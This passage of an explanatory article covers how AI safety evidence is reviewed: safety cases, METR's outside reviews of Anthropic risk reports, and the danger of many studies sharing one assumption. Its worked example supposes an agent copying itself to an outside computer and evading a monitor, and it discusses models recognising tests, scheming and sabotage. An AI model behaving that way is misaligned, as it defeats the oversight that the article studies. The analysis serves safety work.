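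The Alignment Journal's scope makes it a poor fit for most automated research so far. Its rules say a paper's main claim should still matter if "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark" disappeared. The editors reject most benchmark papers without review, along with training methods that offer little beyond a good score. Nearly all of the 1,601 methods from the August study are of that kind. The journal does want theorems, precise conceptual arguments, refutations of published results and rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models. Agents may produce more of these as they improve, and reviewers can't check a conceptual argument by rerunning it.

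Cost would also be a problem. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, partly because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. An agent's method in the August study cost at most about $6 in model use, so reviewing it this way would cost at least about 500 times as much as producing it. A developer would have to choose which results deserve such a review.

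Another response is to leave people out, as in Mirror, an automated journal in which language models conduct and write up research on how language models work. The Alignment Journal's team pointed to it in a comment on one of the team's blog posts. Mirror can keep up with the volume, but its readers still have to decide whether to trust its papers.

### What a safety case contains

Judging whether a model is safe to use requires combining many results, which reviewing papers one at a time doesn't do. A safety case is the most explicit way to combine them. Its *claim* is the statement that must be true for the system to be safe enough. Its *argument* explains why the claim follows from smaller claims, which the *evidence* supports. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the evidence or a step in the argument.

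Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run experiments on its computers for three months.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not copy itself to an outside computer during that time |
| Argument | It is unlikely to try, and a monitor would probably stop it if it did |
| Evidence | No attempts in 3,000 test runs; the monitor stopped 95 of the 100 attempts that staff staged |
| Defeater | The agent may have behaved well because it recognised the tests |

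A reviewer could start by checking the evidence, for example whether any of the 3,000 runs crashed before the agent had a chance to misbehave. The reviewer could then check whether the evidence is strong enough to support the claim. Even with no attempts in 3,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the agent would make 100 attempts if it did 100,000 runs in three months, and a monitor that misses 5% of them would miss five. The claim therefore doesn't follow, even if every number in the table is correct.

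The defeater makes things worse, because an agent that recognises tests could have a much higher rate in real use. The company could respond with tests, based on real work, that the agent can't distinguish from real use. Or it could weaken the claim, for instance by restricting the agent to computers with no outside connection. If the company can't answer the defeater, it should state the remaining doubt in the safety case.

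Reviewers probably have the most trouble with defeaters that nobody has written down. Litvak's AI reviewers had a similar weakness, since the planted errors that every system missed were all deletions.

Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft for decades. Controlled experiments on how many flaws people find in them seem to be very rare, so most of what we know comes from accidents. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and an independent adviser had signed off the work without reading the reports. One accident can't give us a detection rate, but it is a good reason to ask what an outside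 reviewer read.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

AI companies have begun to publish long arguments of this kind. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. Anthropic lists possible defeaters as limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

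METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's reports and models from outside. Its access varied a great deal.

| Published | Subject | What METR had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to its questions |
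| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and its own tests |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by the models in that report was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that assessment but raised concerns, as did Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Anthropic largely accepted both reviews. It thought more time and discussion would have settled some remaining disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

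During METR's (2026) review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR also assessed how much Anthropic had removed from the public version, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR published a review of the new version nine days after receiving it.

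The clearest substantive objections concern Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automating AI research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers doubted the evidence from staff surveys because earlier METR work had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This possibility is a defeater that Anthropic hadn't written down, so outside reviewers can find at least some of the defeaters a company misses. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

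External reviewers sometimes have little time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests through Anthropic's interface. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one staff member. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Developers have also usually had some control over what reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions after hearing its comments. If a company did veto a review, however, readers wouldn't find out, because the review wouldn't be published.

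In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, they found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a question vague enough that experts could be expected to disagree about it.

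Extra access didn't remove the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason is understandable, and METR was free to disclose the redactions, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on those points and have to trust the reviewers.

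The reviews also came late. METR published its two reviews of the August report 97 and 113 days after the date the report covers, and by then METR had already examined Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review itself but had not done so for the August report, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

All these reviews except the work on Mythos 5.1 and the November assessment begin with the company's own argument, which makes it harder for reviewers to think of risks the company has left out. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents this assessment, which covered a single month.

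METR's objections show that outside review can improve a safety argument. But we can't determine METR's detection rate from them, because nobody knows how many flaws the reports contained.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety case can combine sound pieces of evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues consider ten papers by one generation of agents, each suggesting that the next generation isn't scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of how language models behave, for instance that a model acts out one of the characters it learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same direction.

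Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned. Ten studies test it, and each has a 90% chance of being reassuring if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. All ten are reassuring. The remaining risk is:

0.3 × *U* ÷ (0.3 × *U* + 0.7 × *S*)

Here *U* is the probability of ten reassuring studies if the model is unsafe, and *S* is the same probability if it is safe. If the studies are independent, *U* = 0.3¹⁰ and *S* = 0.9¹⁰. Each reassuring study divides the odds of misalignment by three, so ten divide them by 59,049. The risk falls from 30% to about 0.0007%, or roughly one in 138,000.

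Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false, and that if it is, an unsafe model also passes each study with probability 0.9. *S* stays the same, but *U* becomes 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.07. The risk is then about 8%, roughly 11,000 times higher than before.

| Reassuring studies | Risk if studies are independent | Risk with a 20% chance of a shared failure |
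|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 7.9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 7.9% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. If the assumption behind them is false, safe and unsafe models produce the same results, and running more of these studies won't help reviewers distinguish them. This weakens the case for using a large volume of agents' work to make up for doubtful evidence.

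An eleventh study that is just as accurate but doesn't rely on the assumption would help far more. If its result is reassuring, the risk falls from 7.9% to 2.8%. Investigating the assumption itself helps about as much. If reviewers can reduce the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the ten original studies leave a risk of 2.1%. Reviewers would therefore do better to look for assumptions the papers share than to read another ninety papers.

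In its August report, Anthropic uses an argument of this form to claim that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger claim is reasonable if they are largely independent. But if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, both the record of earlier models and the current tests become less reassuring.

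Some correlations are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others come from agents that share training data, or from reviewers who share a bias. According to Bowkis and colleagues, groups of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, papers A and B might each have an independent 50% chance of containing an error, while C contains one exactly when either A or B does, but not both. Someone who knows whether A and B each contain an error can tell whether C does, but comparing the papers in pairs would miss this because knowing about only one of them doesn't help predict another.

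Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

### Proposed aids to judgement

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to help people make these judgements, but they don't report testing any of them on a real claim that a model is aligned.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain statement is a node, and arrows show which statements affect the probability of others. The example above is a small network, with one node for whether the model is safe, another for whether the shared assumption holds, and arrows from both to all ten studies. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed such networks for safety cases in 2020. Drawing one forces people to write down what the studies share, and software can then calculate the probabilities.

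But someone has to supply the probabilities. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the risk after ten studies is 2.1%, and if it has a 40% chance, the risk is 14.6%. The result depends almost entirely on that chance, which nobody has measured, and the network leaves out any assumption that nobody thought of. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. They also found that the methods' supporters usually backed them with an example instead of an experiment. A developer could still use a network to find out which guess affects the result most, as long as it doesn't treat the result as a measurement.

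Experts could supply the guesses through the Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the mid-twentieth century. Each expert answers a question separately and gives reasons. An organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers, often over several rounds. Suppose four experts put the chance that the assumption is false at 5%, and a fifth says 60% because of an experiment the others haven't read. Averaging the answers gives 16% and hides the reason for the disagreement. In a Delphi panel, the others would learn about the experiment without knowing whether a famous colleague or a student had mentioned it.

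Structured discussion of this kind should reduce deference, which may explain some of the agreement that grant panels reach in open discussion. It can't correct a mistake that all five experts share, and they may still converge just to finish the job. The organiser should therefore report the first round of answers as well as the last. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of discussion probably isn't enough on its own.

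In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may only need to examine that step. There is some evidence that this works on simpler questions. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people judging debates about stories they hadn't read got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% without any help. However, the debaters could prove points by quoting the story, and debaters arguing about how a new model will behave in the future would have no such text to quote.

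Bowkis and colleagues see a more basic problem. In most versions of debate, the answer follows logically from the separate steps, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. A good debater could still help a great deal by pointing out that ten studies share an assumption. But the judge would then have to decide whether that assumption has a 5% or a 20% chance of being false, and the debate may not make that easier.

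The Alignment Journal's founders are also watching a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu that reverses these roles. The human author and reviewer would each try to convince an AI arbitrator, since following an argument between two experts takes less skill than reviewing a paper. Allen-Zhu and Xu tried this on a real rejection from ICLR 2025. The founders expect it to work better for factual disputes than for questions about a paper's importance.

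Another way to handle the volume of research is for agents to periodically condense it into a few new papers that keep as much of the information as possible. To score the result, a separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then review the new papers carefully. For five papers, three ten-hour reviews of each would take 150 hours, compared with more than 14,000 hours for three much quicker reviews of every method in the August study. There would also be fewer correlations to work out.

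However, this score measures faithfulness to the original research, including its mistakes. If all the original papers depend on a false assumption, a condensed version that keeps the assumption will predict their conclusions well. Reviewers might notice the assumption more easily in five papers than in 1,600, but only if the agents state it. It would be worth asking the agents for a list of the most widely shared assumptions and, for each one, at least one experiment that would give a different result if the assumption were false. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would take less work, but people would have to trust its choice.

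Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing the review process itself. A red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team of reviewers would try to find them with the help of other agents. Because the test covers a whole body of evidence, it could include flaws that no single paper reveals, such as the undisclosed use of the same faulty dataset in ten studies. It is the only one of these aids that would directly measure a detection rate. But the red team can plant only errors it can think of, so a high detection rate may reflect the narrow range of planted errors rather than the reviewers' skill.

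Such tests need questions with known answers, which are rare in alignment. One solution is to use tasks that specialists can judge easily but other people can't, and measure how much each aid helps the non-specialists. Another is to use research completed after the agents' training data ends, so the agents don't already know the results. Predicting whether a new model will scheme is a different, harder problem, but an aid that failed on these tests would probably fail there too.

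Companies could start by testing the reviews they already commission. With METR's agreement, Anthropic could add a few false steps to a confidential draft and see how many the reviewers caught before giving them the real version. Comparing two independent reviews would take even less work, and Anthropic's 2025 report already had two. If one team found ten flaws and the other eight, with four in common, the second team caught 40% of the first team's flaws. This suggests that the second team's eight are about 40% of the total, so the report would contain around twenty flaws, and the two teams together would have missed six. The true number would be higher if the same flaws were hard for both teams to see, because those flaws would rarely appear on either list.
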